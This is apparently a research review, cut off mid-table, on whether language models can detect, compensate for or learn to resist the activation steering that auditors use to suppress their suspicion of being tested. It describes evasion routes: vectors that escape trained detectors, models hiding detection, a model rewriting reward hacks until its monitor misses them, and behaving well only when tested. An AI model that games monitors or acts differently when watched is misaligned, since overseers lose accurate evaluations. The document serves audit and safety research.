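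Singh and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task without revealing a general capacity. This objection applies more to a LoRA adapter, which changes weights throughout the model, than to a bias vector. Gemma 2 9B offers some evidence on both sides. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that the original model's later layers already transformed injected vectors in a regular way, but towards a direction that did not produce a report. Training seems to have redirected this process.

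These results show that models can learn to detect steering with little training. An auditor who finds that one model rarely detects steering therefore cannot assume the same of its successor after another round of training. The results do not show that developers are training frontier models to detect steering, and a developer who relies on steered audits would have no reason to.

### Why some vectors escaped the trained detectors

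A detector trained on one kind of steering vector may miss another. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this in Gemma by building vectors in several other ways and scaling them to the same length. The detection rate closely followed the cosine similarity between the new vector and the one the method used in training would have produced. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

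| How the vector was built | Cosine with training vector | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge-regression probe | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The matched filter explains this pattern because a detector tuned to v measures only the part of a disturbance that lies along v. If activations vary equally in all directions, a vector of the same length at an angle θ to v has an effective SNR equal to the original times cos θ. With an original SNR of 4, a cosine of 0.70 reduces the SNR to 2.8, and the detector catches the vector 68% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate. A cosine of 0.29 reduces the SNR to less than 1.2 and the detection rate to about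 12%. Because the detector uses a threshold, detection falls steeply as similarity gradually declines, and the measured fall was even steeper than this calculation predicts.

Inside Gemma, the changes caused by different concept vectors first pointed in different directions, then gradually turned towards a shared one over later layers. Their average cosine with this shared direction rose from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the final layer. The researchers fitted a simple linear map, plus a constant, to predict each vector's final form from its starting form. When they added the predicted change directly at the final layer, the model's probability of reporting an injection was 0.503, almost exactly what ordinary steering produced. Adding the original vector there gave 0.326, slightly below the probability without steering. The later layers therefore have to transform a vector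 before the model reports it, and the trained model transforms only some kinds of vector in the right way.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training produced a detector for particular directions, not for anything unusual. But their training data included random vectors of matching length with "no injection" as the correct answer, so the models' near-zero detection of random directions is partly a result of being trained not to report them. A developer or training process that rewarded models for reporting every disturbance might produce a broader detector. However, when Hahami and colleagues trained on random noise alone, the smallest model's accuracy rose only to 14.9%, so a broad detector may be harder to train.

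It is unclear whether the trained detectors would notice an audit's vector. All the concept vectors, including those for the 121 new concepts, came from subtracting the same set of everyday words, so the models may have learned partly to recognise a trace that this subtraction left in every vector. An evaluation-awareness vector comes from a different subtraction, between test prompts and deployment prompts. Neither study tested such a vector.

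An auditor could try to exploit this weakness by choosing a vector unlike any the model is likely to have encountered. But the vector would also have to suppress the model's suspicion, and the comparison of methods measured only detection. A first principal component may have gone undetected partly because it represented the concept badly. No method in the comparison had a cosine between 0.29 and 0.70, so the results also do not show how different a vector must be to go undetected.

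The surrounding text also affected the detectors' accuracy. Gemma named the injected concept in 70% of trials when the prompt discussed a different concept at length, compared with 89% when the prompt only claimed that the researchers were injecting a different one. An audit scenario contains far more text than either prompt, so a trained detector might perform worse there than in these tests.

### Detection without resistance

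A model that detects steering might still be unable to prevent its effects. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of their trained models towards specific wrong answers to 150 factual questions. Averaged over six steering strengths, all five gave the targeted wrong answer more often than the original models did. The smallest increase, 4.3 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B, could be due to chance. The largest was 25.4 points in Gemma 2 9B, whose rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

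Part of this increase comes from how the test counted answers. Strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and the test counted incoherent replies as resistance because they did not contain the targeted wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent at the same strengths and gave the wrong answer.

The second test used 100 harmful requests and a vector that pushed Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with them.

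| Steering strength α | Original model complies | Trained model complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
| 32 | 19% | 55% |

The trained model complied with 23% of the requests before any steering, so detection training had already weakened its refusals. Whether training also made the model easier to steer depends on how the effect is measured. The strongest steering raised compliance by 32 percentage points in the trained model and 18 in the original, but it multiplied the odds of compliance by about 4 in the trained model and about 23 in the original. The last figure is uncertain because the original's starting rate is based on a single compliant reply. The table clearly shows that the trained model did not resist steering, but it is weaker evidence that detection training increased steering's effect.

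Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two explanations. The first is that the model detects the vector and generates an answer through different pathways. The later layers convert the disturbance into a report, but the result does not feed back to cancel the disturbance's effect on other outputs. The second is that fine-tuning damaged the models, overwriting some of what they used to recall facts and refuse harmful requests. Gemma, which had the largest increase in wrong answers, also had severe drops in its general benchmark scores.

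The experiments cannot separate these explanations because they compared the trained models only with the originals. A better control would be another copy of each model, fine-tuned the same amount but with the labels for steered and unsteered examples shuffled. If that copy were as easy to steer as the trained model, the damage from fine-tuning would explain the result. Until someone runs this control, the finding supports only the conclusion that learning to report steering does not automatically bring the ability to resist it.

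That conclusion is only limited reassurance for an auditor, because the models had learned to answer questions about injections and their training gave them no reason to use the answer for anything else. A strategic model that took steering as a sign of a test could choose to behave well without cancelling the vector. The wrong-answer and compliance tests did not measure this response.

### Steering below the detection threshold

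If detection rises steeply with strength, an auditor can try to steer strongly enough to suppress suspicion but weakly enough to go unnoticed. This is possible only if the effect requires less strength than the model needs to notice the steering. Both thresholds depend on the vector, the layer and the model, so the auditor has to search for a strength that works.

A developer published a prototype search tool in September 2026. For each layer, the tool finds the strongest steering that leaves the model coherent and able to answer simple questions, then tests fractions of that strength. Another model scores how much more the injected concept shows up in steered replies than in unsteered ones. To measure detection, the tool begins the model's reply with a statement that the model detects an injected thought, lets the model say what the thought is about, and counts a detection if it names the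 right concept.

The developer searched settings for three concepts in Gemma-3-27B. The most promising setting was for "silk", at layer 29 of 62 and 85% of the maximum strength, with an effect score of 48.2% and a detection rate of zero. For "garlic", almost every setting with an effect above 30% had a detection rate above 90%. A few settings for "wrists" looked slightly promising, but the developer ran too few trials to rely on them. The same search in Qwen3-32B was uninformative because the effect never exceeded 5.6% and the model named the right concept in only one of 14,040 trials.

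The result for "silk" suggests that steering can be effective at a setting where the model does not report it, but the result for "garlic" shows that an auditor cannot count on finding such a setting. The effect score measured how much silk appeared in stories and descriptions, and suppressing a belief about being tested is a different task that might require more or less strength.

A search can also find settings that look good only by luck. If the model would name the concept in 10% of trials at some setting, there is still about a 4% chance that it would never name the concept in 30 trials. A search over hundreds of settings would probably find several such cases. An auditor would have to retest the chosen setting with new trials before relying on it.

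The tool's biggest weakness is that it measures whether a model names the injected concept and treats this as detection. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, naming and detection rely on largely separate mechanisms, with naming occurring in later layers. A model that never outputs "silk" may therefore still have detected a disturbance. The models Lederman and Mahowald tested often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Concept leakage can also cause the opposite error, by putting the word "garlic" into the reply of a model that detected nothing.

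Asking a model directly about injections would not settle whether it had detected one, because a model can have a strong internal signal of steering and still deny it, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found. The bias-vector experiment also suggests this, since a constant change was enough to turn many denials into correct reports. A strategic model would also have a reason to hide that it had noticed, since admitting it would warn the auditor.

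A more demanding test would be to train a copy of the model to detect the audit's own vector. The auditor could lower the steering strength until the copy could no longer tell steered runs from unsteered ones, then audit the original model at that strength, since fine-tuning might change the copy's behaviour. If the copy failed after substantial training, the original would be unlikely to succeed without any. But the copy might also fail because it was trained poorly, and a strength low enough to escape detection might be too weak to suppress suspicion.

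The usable range also has an upper limit, where steering makes the model incoherent. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal online post, argues that this range will narrow as models become more capable. Its author tried to steer Gemma 3 models of several sizes into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. Five simple Python problems measured how much ability the models lost. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while keeping much of their coding ability, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. Two more factual questions, tried on the three smaller models, showed the same pattern.

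This is weak evidence about audits. The author used a simple vector made from one pair of words, and commenters on the post suggested steering at more layers and using better vectors. Larger models may also store facts more redundantly, which would make a false answer unusually hard to produce. The author accepts that a clear, well-known fact may be harder to override than a model's vague inference that it is being tested. Anthropic did greatly reduce Claude Opus 4.6's remarks about being tested while keeping its output coherent.

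However, a model that reliably recognises tests from many separate clues may come to believe it is being tested almost as firmly as it believes an ordinary fact. An auditor would then need stronger steering to suppress that belief, and stronger steering is easier for the model to notice and more likely to disrupt its reasoning. A steering strength that worked on one model is therefore poor evidence that a usable strength exists for the next.

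## Whether models can compensate while steering is active

A model can compensate for steering without noticing it. Later layers may offset a change made in earlier ones, which researchers call self-repair. A model may also detect an error in what it has just written and correct it in the text that follows. A strategic model might deliberately produce the behaviour it wants evaluators to see. Researchers have measured self-repair and correction during generation, mostly in small or older models, but deliberate compensation is still a hypothesis.

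### Self-repair in later layers

Researchers first saw self-repair when disabling part of a model did less damage than they expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the score of the model's preferred next word. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

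In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, even when they disabled only one attention head. They show that it doesn't require a backup component. Suppose an early component adds 1 point to a word's score and a later one reacts by subtracting 0.7. Disabling the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score drops by only 0.3.

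In Rushing and Nanda's tests, self-repair was incomplete and erratic, ranging from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the original effect on others. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model produces its answer. Disabling a component usually shortens the stream, so rescaling amplifies what is left. This part of self-repair is a mathematical side effect, not the purposeful repair they had first assumed. Normalisation also weakens steering slightly. Adding a perpendicular steering vector a quarter as long as the residual stream lengthens the stream by 3%, and rescaling then shrinks everything, including the vector, by 3%.

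Those experiments removed something, whereas steering usually adds something. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concept vectors into Llama-3.1-8B and tracked them through the later layers. The part of the disturbance along the injected direction shrank roughly exponentially, and the activations drifted back towards those of an unsteered run. Some of this may happen because later layers rotate the vector rather than cancel it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa saw later layers of Gemma rotate concept vectors towards a shared direction, and a rotated vector can still affect the answer.

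Stronger steering may be harder for a model to offset. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers steered a signal at layer 6 that tracks how far the refinement has gone. By the final layers, their probes could barely distinguish steered activations from unsteered ones, except when the researchers had steered the signal towards extreme values.

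Models may compensate for steering through a mechanism that operates even when nobody interferes with them. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction grew roughly in proportion, but it weakened when they increased the contribution further.

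The correction was selective. If the next layer responds to a small push Δ along some direction by adding λΔ, the push that remains is

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ.

In Llama 3.1 8B, for the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, λ clustered around −1, which erases the push, and around 0.5, which increases it by half. A layer could therefore erase one steering vector and amplify another of the same length. Patrawala and colleagues did not test steering vectors, but they suggest that steering may have to exceed the correction to have any effect, and that testers could look for directions the next layer leaves unchanged.

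Because of self-repair, a steering vector may be weaker than the auditor intended by the time it reaches the layers where the model decides what to do. If later layers offset 70% of the vector, the auditor would have to steer about 3.3 times as hard for the same effect. The layers just after the injection would still receive the vector at full strength, so the steering could be easy to detect but weak in its effect. Hahami and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they steered one of five sentences. Every attention head in the layer after the injection identified the steered sentence, but accuracy fell to an average of 37% in the late layers, where guessing would give 20%.

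Self-repair may also weaken the audit's vector and the random control vector by different amounts. A fair comparison would match the two on how much of each remains in later layers, as well as on initial length.

Steering at several layers is the obvious remedy. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds a matching vector at each of a series of layers so that the residual stream cannot recover between them. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 already used vectors from every layer, and the sharp fall in the model's remarks about testing shows that self-repair did not undo the steering completely. Removing a direction at only one layer would be more vulnerable, because a later layer could derive the same information from the prompt again.

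Self-repair doesn't require a model to recognise anything or have a goal, so it gives no reason to suspect deception. Auditors can also measure it fairly easily by comparing steered and unsteered activations several layers after the injection. Patrawala and colleagues found the layer-by-layer correction at different model sizes but did not establish that it grows with capability.

### Recovery during generation

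A language model's earlier output becomes part of its input as it writes, so it can correct a mistake that steering has caused. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "endogenous steering resistance" for cases where a model recovers this way while the steering continues. The paper tests Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

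Each model answered 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while the researchers boosted an autoencoder feature for an unrelated subject at every token the model generated. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A Claude model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, then scored each one. The researchers counted a recovery as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

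In one steered response, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a proper explanation, raising its score from 0 to 75. The second attempt also contained a stray reference to a law of optics, so the steering was still having some effect.

Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, and each of the smaller models recovered in under 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. Llama-3.3-70B recovered at a similar rate when steered with vectors built from Wikipedia articles (3.6% of 278 responses), so the result doesn't depend on autoencoder features. The table shows how often this model restarted under different conditions, and how often the new attempt was better.

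| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Started again | Recovered successfully |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Prompt to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| 26 features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features switched off | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. The model restarted four times as often, but about half of the restarts succeeded with or without the prompt. Prompts that named the boosted feature and told the model to ignore it also helped, but less. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the self-monitoring prompt may only have encouraged phrases such as "wait, that's not right", without engaging any existing ability to monitor itself.

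To find features involved in recovery, the researchers looked for ones that responded differently when an answer was paired with the wrong question than with its own, and found 26. Switching these off cut successful recoveries by about a quarter and barely changed the first attempts, while switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them. About half of the features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so the set is not simply an off-topic detector. On 20 new questions, with about 240 responses in each condition, recoveries fell from 12 to 9 when the features were off, but a drop that small could easily be chance.

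Scale may explain the gap between the large Llama model and the others, but the study cannot establish this because it covers five models from two families, which differ in architecture and training as well as size. The researchers also steered Llama-3.3-70B about 41% of the way through its layers and three of the four smaller models about 60% of the way through. They chose the earlier layer partly because it gave clearer recoveries, and suggest that it leaves the model more layers to correct the disturbance. They cite an earlier finding that steering affected larger Llama 2 models less, which fits a scale effect but doesn't show that recovery was the cause.

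The 3.8% also excludes recoveries without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second scoring method that looked for gradual improvement, but a human rater disagreed with most of the recoveries it flagged, so they did not rely on it. Such silent recoveries could be more or less common than explicit ones in the smaller models.

Recovery was most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering rarely pushed the model off-topic, and stronger steering made it repeat itself. Auditors who use the strongest steering that keeps the output coherent probably work near the range where the model can recover.

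### Reading the text or sensing the steering

Reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so a restart under steering isn't by itself evidence that the model has noticed something wrong with its activations. In a prefill control, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the opening of an off-topic response that steering had produced and let it continue. Depending on the length of the opening, the model tried to correct itself in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. Steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. In comparable runs with steering on throughout, the model tried to correct itself in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those attempts succeeded.

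The model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain. Once it has written a few relevant sentences, they might be enough to keep it on topic. The researchers checked this in 447 successful recoveries by scoring steered text that followed different openings. Steered text scored 8.7 with no opening and 30.4 after a relevant opening that was written without steering and was the same length as the model's own corrected text. The text the model actually wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5.

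Relevant text alone accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the particular words the model used to correct itself, internal processes that resist the steering, or both. Selection probably also contributes, because the researchers picked these episodes for their better later attempts, whereas the continuations after a matched opening were new and included any failures. A fairer test would also generate new continuations from the model's own corrections.

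The researchers also tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B to recover by fine-tuning it on invented responses, each with an off-topic passage, an admission of the error and an answer to the question. They trained it only on the admission and the answer. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They tested only one training method on one small model, and none of the training took place under steering.

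### Why a missing suspicion is harder to notice

A steered audit usually leaves no error in the text as obvious as a paragraph about cooking in reply to a question about closets. When steering suppresses the thought that a scenario may be a test, the model writes a response without that thought, as it would in most ordinary conversations. In the honeypot where steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files, the transcript reads like that of an agent working through its tasks, and nothing in it shows that a suspicion is missing.

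McKenzie and colleagues deliberately studied steering that is easier for models to notice. They excluded abstract features because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal, and they list steering of evaluation awareness as an open question. Their 3.8% figure therefore does not estimate how often a model would recover during an audit. That rate could be much lower because the steering is harder to notice, or higher in a more capable model.

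Even during steering, a model might write a plan to delete evidence, reread it, notice that something looks wrong and refuse to go on. This recovery doesn't necessarily distort the audit, since a model that would also stop in real use is safer for it. But the result is misleading if rereading the plan makes the model suspect a test again and it stops for that reason. Auditors should therefore record what the model first tried to do as well as how the run ended.

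With the prefill control, an auditor could give the unsteered model the openings of steered and unsteered transcripts and compare how often it changes course or mentions a test after each. If it did so much more often after the steered openings, the steering would be leaving clues in the text that a more attentive model might use.

Models trained to reason at length may also have more opportunity to recover. McKenzie and colleagues note that such models often correct themselves partway through an answer even without steering, but none of the five models they tested was one. Frontier models that write long reasoning before acting could catch more errors when there are errors to catch, but this is an extrapolation.

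### What deliberate compensation would require

To compensate deliberately, a strategic model would have to notice the change, attribute it to evaluators, know which behaviour to restore, and restore it while the steering continued. The evidence on each step comes from separate experiments, most of which involved no strategic behaviour.

The evidence is strongest that models can notice steering, although most of it comes from tests that used ordinary concepts and models that had been told an injection was possible. Visible recovery adds little to this evidence, because the prefill control shows that a model can correct off-topic text without sensing any steering.

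There is much less evidence that a model would attribute a disturbance to evaluators on its own. Experimenters usually tell the model in the prompt that a researcher may be injecting thoughts, so it doesn't have to work out who is responsible. Singh and colleagues found that two open models could not tell an injection from a strange prompt. A frontier model that knows how developers test their systems might attribute a disturbance to evaluators once it noticed one, but the experiments don't show this.

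In the off-topic experiments, the model could easily tell which topic to return to, because the question was still in the prompt. In a safety test, a model would have to infer what the evaluators wanted to see. This is obvious when the request is plainly harmful, but in more complicated tasks, the agents that Hsu and Arnesen studied often misread the purpose of the test and did worse as a result. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also raises the possibility that a steered model complies because it has noticed the steering, in which case noticing could help the auditor.

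The last requirement, restoring the behaviour under steering, has the least support. Llama-3.3-70B's restarts helped only about half the time, practice at restarting did not make Llama-3.1-8B's attempts more successful, and training the models in Fonseca Rivera and Africa to detect steering did not make them resist it. But these results may understate what models could do in an audit. An off-topic vector interferes with every sentence of the answer, while a vector that suppresses suspicion could leave the model's ability to refuse largely intact. If the vector overlapped with refusal, restoring the behaviour would be harder.

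Because all four steps have to succeed, small improvements in each could make a model compensate much more often. If a model managed each step half the time, given that it had managed the ones before, it would compensate in about 6% of runs. At 80% for each step, it would compensate in 41%. These figures are invented, but they show why a low rate in one generation of models is weak evidence about the next. An auditor who makes any one step much harder also lowers the overall rate in proportion.

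### What noticing steering would reveal

Bayes' rule shows how far noticing steering could raise a model's belief that it is being tested. Suppose the model starts at 10%, and that evaluators steer it in every test and nobody steers it in ordinary use. Suppose also that it notices steering in 63.8% of steered runs and wrongly thinks it has noticed some in 7.3% of unsteered ones. Those are the rates that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports for a version of Gemma3-27B with its refusal direction removed. After noticing, the probability of a test is

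(0.10 × 0.638) ÷ (0.10 × 0.638 + 0.90 × 0.073) = 0.0638 ÷ 0.1295 ≈ 49%.

Noticing steering would therefore leave the model close to undecided about whether it is being tested, even though it usually detects steering. Ordinary use is nine times as common as testing in this example and produces about as many false alarms as tests produce correct detections. If steering had lowered the model's suspicion from 50% to 10%, noticing it would undo almost the whole effect. If the model noticed nothing, its suspicion would fall to about 4%.

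The result depends on steering happening only in tests. If developers also steered a fifth of ordinary conversations, noticing the steering would raise the model's belief that it is being tested from 10% to only about 28%. If they steered ordinary conversations as often as tests, the belief would stay at 10%. However, steering real users' conversations just to hide the tests would probably make some answers worse.

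The figures also don't describe a normal model in an audit, because the researchers had altered Gemma and told it to expect injections, and the rates are averages over many concepts. The unaltered model had a detection rate of 10.8% and, as estimated earlier, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. At those rates, noticing steering would raise the same 10% belief to about 71%. A model that rarely notices steering can therefore learn more from noticing it than one that notices often but raises many false alarms.

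Real models may not update their beliefs in this way, especially during an audit, because the steering acts against the conclusion that they are being tested. A model might sense a disturbance and still not draw that conclusion. Auditors could check by telling a steered model that someone has altered its activations, without saying why, then measuring whether signs of suspicion return. If those signs returned, steering would not be enough to suppress suspicion in a model that had noticed the steering.

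## Whether training on steered evaluations would teach resistance

Training models to detect steering did not make them resist it, and training Llama-3.1-8B to correct itself did not make its corrections more successful. Neither kind of training rewarded a model for behaving well while someone was steering it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance may have to be a training target in its own right. Training a model on steered evaluations would make resistance a target, perhaps without the developer intending it. McKenzie and colleagues add that a model can't tell useful steering from an attack. Training a model to resist hostile steering could therefore weaken the developer's own steering audits, even if the model never trained on those audits.

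### How an audit can shape the model it tests

Audits can contaminate a model's training in four ways, of which direct training on steered runs optimises most strongly against the audit. The developer adds the steering vector, lets the model act, and adjusts the weights to make misbehaviour less likely. Each run can change millions of weights in whatever way improves the score, including ways that exploit a weakness in the vector, the scenario or the grader.

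A developer may find misbehaviour under steering, add training data to correct it and run the audit again, perhaps many times. No steered run enters the training data, but the developer keeps only the changes that improve the audit result. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, warns that frequent iteration of this kind can cause the same overfitting as training on an evaluation directly.

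A test in the same document suggests how much repeated feedback matters. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts that contained reward hacks (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) so that its training monitor would be less likely to catch them. After one attempt, the monitor still rated every hack a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning, the monitor rated about 40% of the hacks as less than severe.

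Choosing among checkpoints by their steered results is weaker than training on those results, because the developer can only pick from models that training has already produced. Choosing one of eight conveys at most three bits of information. The chosen checkpoint's score can still be misleading. If ten checkpoints all misbehave in 5% of steered runs and the developer tests each one 100 times, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will show a rate of 2% or less. Fresh runs on the chosen checkpoint would correct this error, but they would not help if it was chosen because its good behaviour had come to depend on some sign of testing that the vector doesn't suppress.

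Published descriptions of steered audits put the least pressure on a model to resist steering, since nobody adjusts the model to improve a result. They could still matter a good deal for a strategic model, because it could learn from them what a disturbance in its activations might mean. Anthropic keeps public evaluation datasets out of its training data by using canary strings, which are distinctive markers placed in a file, but news stories and forum posts about steered audits usually don't contain them.

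### Two ways to pass the same audit

A toy model shows what direct training could change. Let s be 1 when steering suppresses the model's suspicion and 0 when it does not, and suppose that

log-odds of misbehaviour = b + ws.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the misbehaviour rate. The number b is the model's general tendency to misbehave, and w is how strongly the steered direction is linked to behaviour. With b = −3 and w = 2, the log-odds are −3 without steering and −1 with it, so the model misbehaves in 4.7% of unsteered runs and 27% of steered ones.

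Suppose training penalises misbehaviour under steering until the steered rate falls to 4.7%. Training could achieve this by lowering b from −3 to −5 while keeping the link at w = 2, which would also reduce the unsteered rate to 0.7%. Or it could remove the link by reducing w from 2 to 0, and both rates would be 4.7%.

In steered runs s is always 1, so lowering b has the same effect as lowering w by the same amount. Gradient descent on these two numbers alone would lower each by 1 and leave the unsteered rate at 1.8%. In a real model, the result would depend on the rest of the training. If the developer also penalised refusals of harmless requests, training would be less likely to make the model more cautious in general and more likely to cut the link that w represents.

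Cutting the link sounds like what a developer should want, since the model's good behaviour no longer depends on the steered representation. But the model may represent the possibility of a test in two places, only one of which the audit's vector suppresses. The formula then becomes

log-odds of misbehaviour = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are each 1 when the corresponding sign of a test is absent. Steering sets s₁ to 1 and leaves s₂ at 0. In real use both are 1, assuming that the model suspects nothing there.

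| | Unsteered test | Steered test | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (b = −3, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0) | 4.7% | 27% | 27% |
| General tendency lowered (b = −5, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0) | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Link cut (b = −3, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0) | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Link moved (b = −3, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2) | 4.7% | 4.7% | 27% |

The last two models behave identically in both tests, but one of them is no safer in real use than the model before training. More runs of the same audit would only measure the same two rates more precisely. An auditor can only tell the models apart by suppressing the other sign of testing or by observing them in real use.

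Every steered training run is still a test, and most of the prompts still contain some clue that it is one. A model that behaves well only when such a clue is present would score as highly as one that always behaves well, so training would not favor the safer model.

### Training with a vector switched on

No published experiment has trained a model on steered evaluation-awareness tests, but researchers have trained models while adding other steering vectors. In preventative steering, a developer fine-tunes a model on data that displays a bad trait while adding a vector for that trait, then removes the vector after training. Because the vector already produces the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it.

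The method comes from the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* by Chen and colleagues. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested how it works, mainly by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers to ordinary questions. During training, they added an "evil" vector at layer 20 for all tokens. A judging model then scored the trained model's answers for malice from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after training without the vector and 33.3 after training with it. Random vectors of the same length left 98% of the malice in place. A much stronger "evil" vector lowered the score to 2.8, but strong settings also stopped the model from learning a harmless habit in the same data, writing in capitals.

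The researchers also found that, without the vector, training on the malicious data pushed the model's activations in the "evil" direction. With the vector switched on, the activations already went further in that direction than fitting the data required, so training pushed them back. After training, with the vector removed, the model's activations lay further from "evil" than the original model's. This push away from "evil" explains only part of the protection. When the researchers removed it in a shorter experiment, the malice score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still well below the 90.0 after training without the vector.

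Training on steered evaluations might cause similar pushback. If a developer adds a vector that makes the situation seem real and rewards good behaviour, training could change the weights to restore the model's sense of being tested. With the vector off, the model would then be more suspicious than before, including in ordinary use. In the toy model, this added suspicion gives the same rates as lowering the general tendency to misbehave. The model would behave well in use only because it was permanently suspicious, so anything that convinced it that it wasn't being tested could undo the improvement. An auditor could look for such a shift by measuring the model's average activation along the vector on ordinary prompts before and after training.

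That prediction extrapolates from a persona to a belief, and training with a vector can also have effects largely unrelated to the vector's target. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used the method to try to reduce hallucination in three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. As they raised the steering strength from zero to its maximum, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. The hallucination score stayed at 70% or higher in all three.

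Much of that fall may only have reversed damage, because fine-tuning on the hallucination data without steering seems to have weakened refusal. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Even so, the experiment gives developers reason to check what has changed when misbehaviour falls after training under steering, because the model may refuse more while its behaviour depends on suspicion as much as before.

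### Training with a direction removed

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations in ways chosen to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that this can protect models against hidden triggers and new kinds of attack without examples of either. It also describes cases where training for robustness made a model less robust to new failures. The disturbances in latent adversarial training don't target any one concept, so it is only loosely similar to training on steered runs.

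Refusal-feature adversarial training is closer. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, fine-tuned three open models to refuse 5,000 harmful requests and to answer a similar number of harmless ones helpfully. During some of the training on harmful requests, they removed the refusal direction, which is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They recalculated the direction every four training steps because it changes as the weights do.

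The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses before and after this training. The last column is the gap between the two conditions in log-odds, which corresponds to w in the toy model.

| | No intervention | Refusal direction removed | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.4% → 7.6% | 53.3% → 10.4% | 2.3 → 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% → 5.8% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
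| Gemma-7B | 28.7% → 5.2% | 92.8% → 18.8% | 3.5 → 1.4 |

Both outcomes in the toy model seem to occur. Training mainly reduced the direction's effect on behaviour in Llama, mainly lowered the general tendency to comply in Mistral, and did about as much of each in Gemma. This split is approximate because the two conditions may not have used exactly the same requests. Models given ordinary refusal training, without the direction removed during training, gave harmful responses 44.2–70.0% of the time when the researchers removed it afterwards.

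Some of the improvement was real robustness, because it extended to prompt-based attacks that were not used in training. For example, one automated attack that rewrites requests until they succeed worked on Llama 29.9% of the time before training and 11.5% after. Other attacks still succeeded by getting the model to use Italian or slang, which differed from the text the researchers had used to calculate the direction. The training needed only about half as many extra forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning, so compute would not stop a developer from doing the same with an evaluation-awareness vector.

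The best evidence that a model's dependence on a direction can move comes from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its method, DeepRefusal, calculates the refusal direction once, from the original model. During training, it removes that direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, with a probability the researchers set, and trains the model to refuse after the opening of a harmful answer. The researchers then tested the trained models by removing either the original model's direction or a new one calculated from the trained model.

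| Model and training | Harmful responses, original direction removed | Harmful responses, new direction removed |
|---|---|---|
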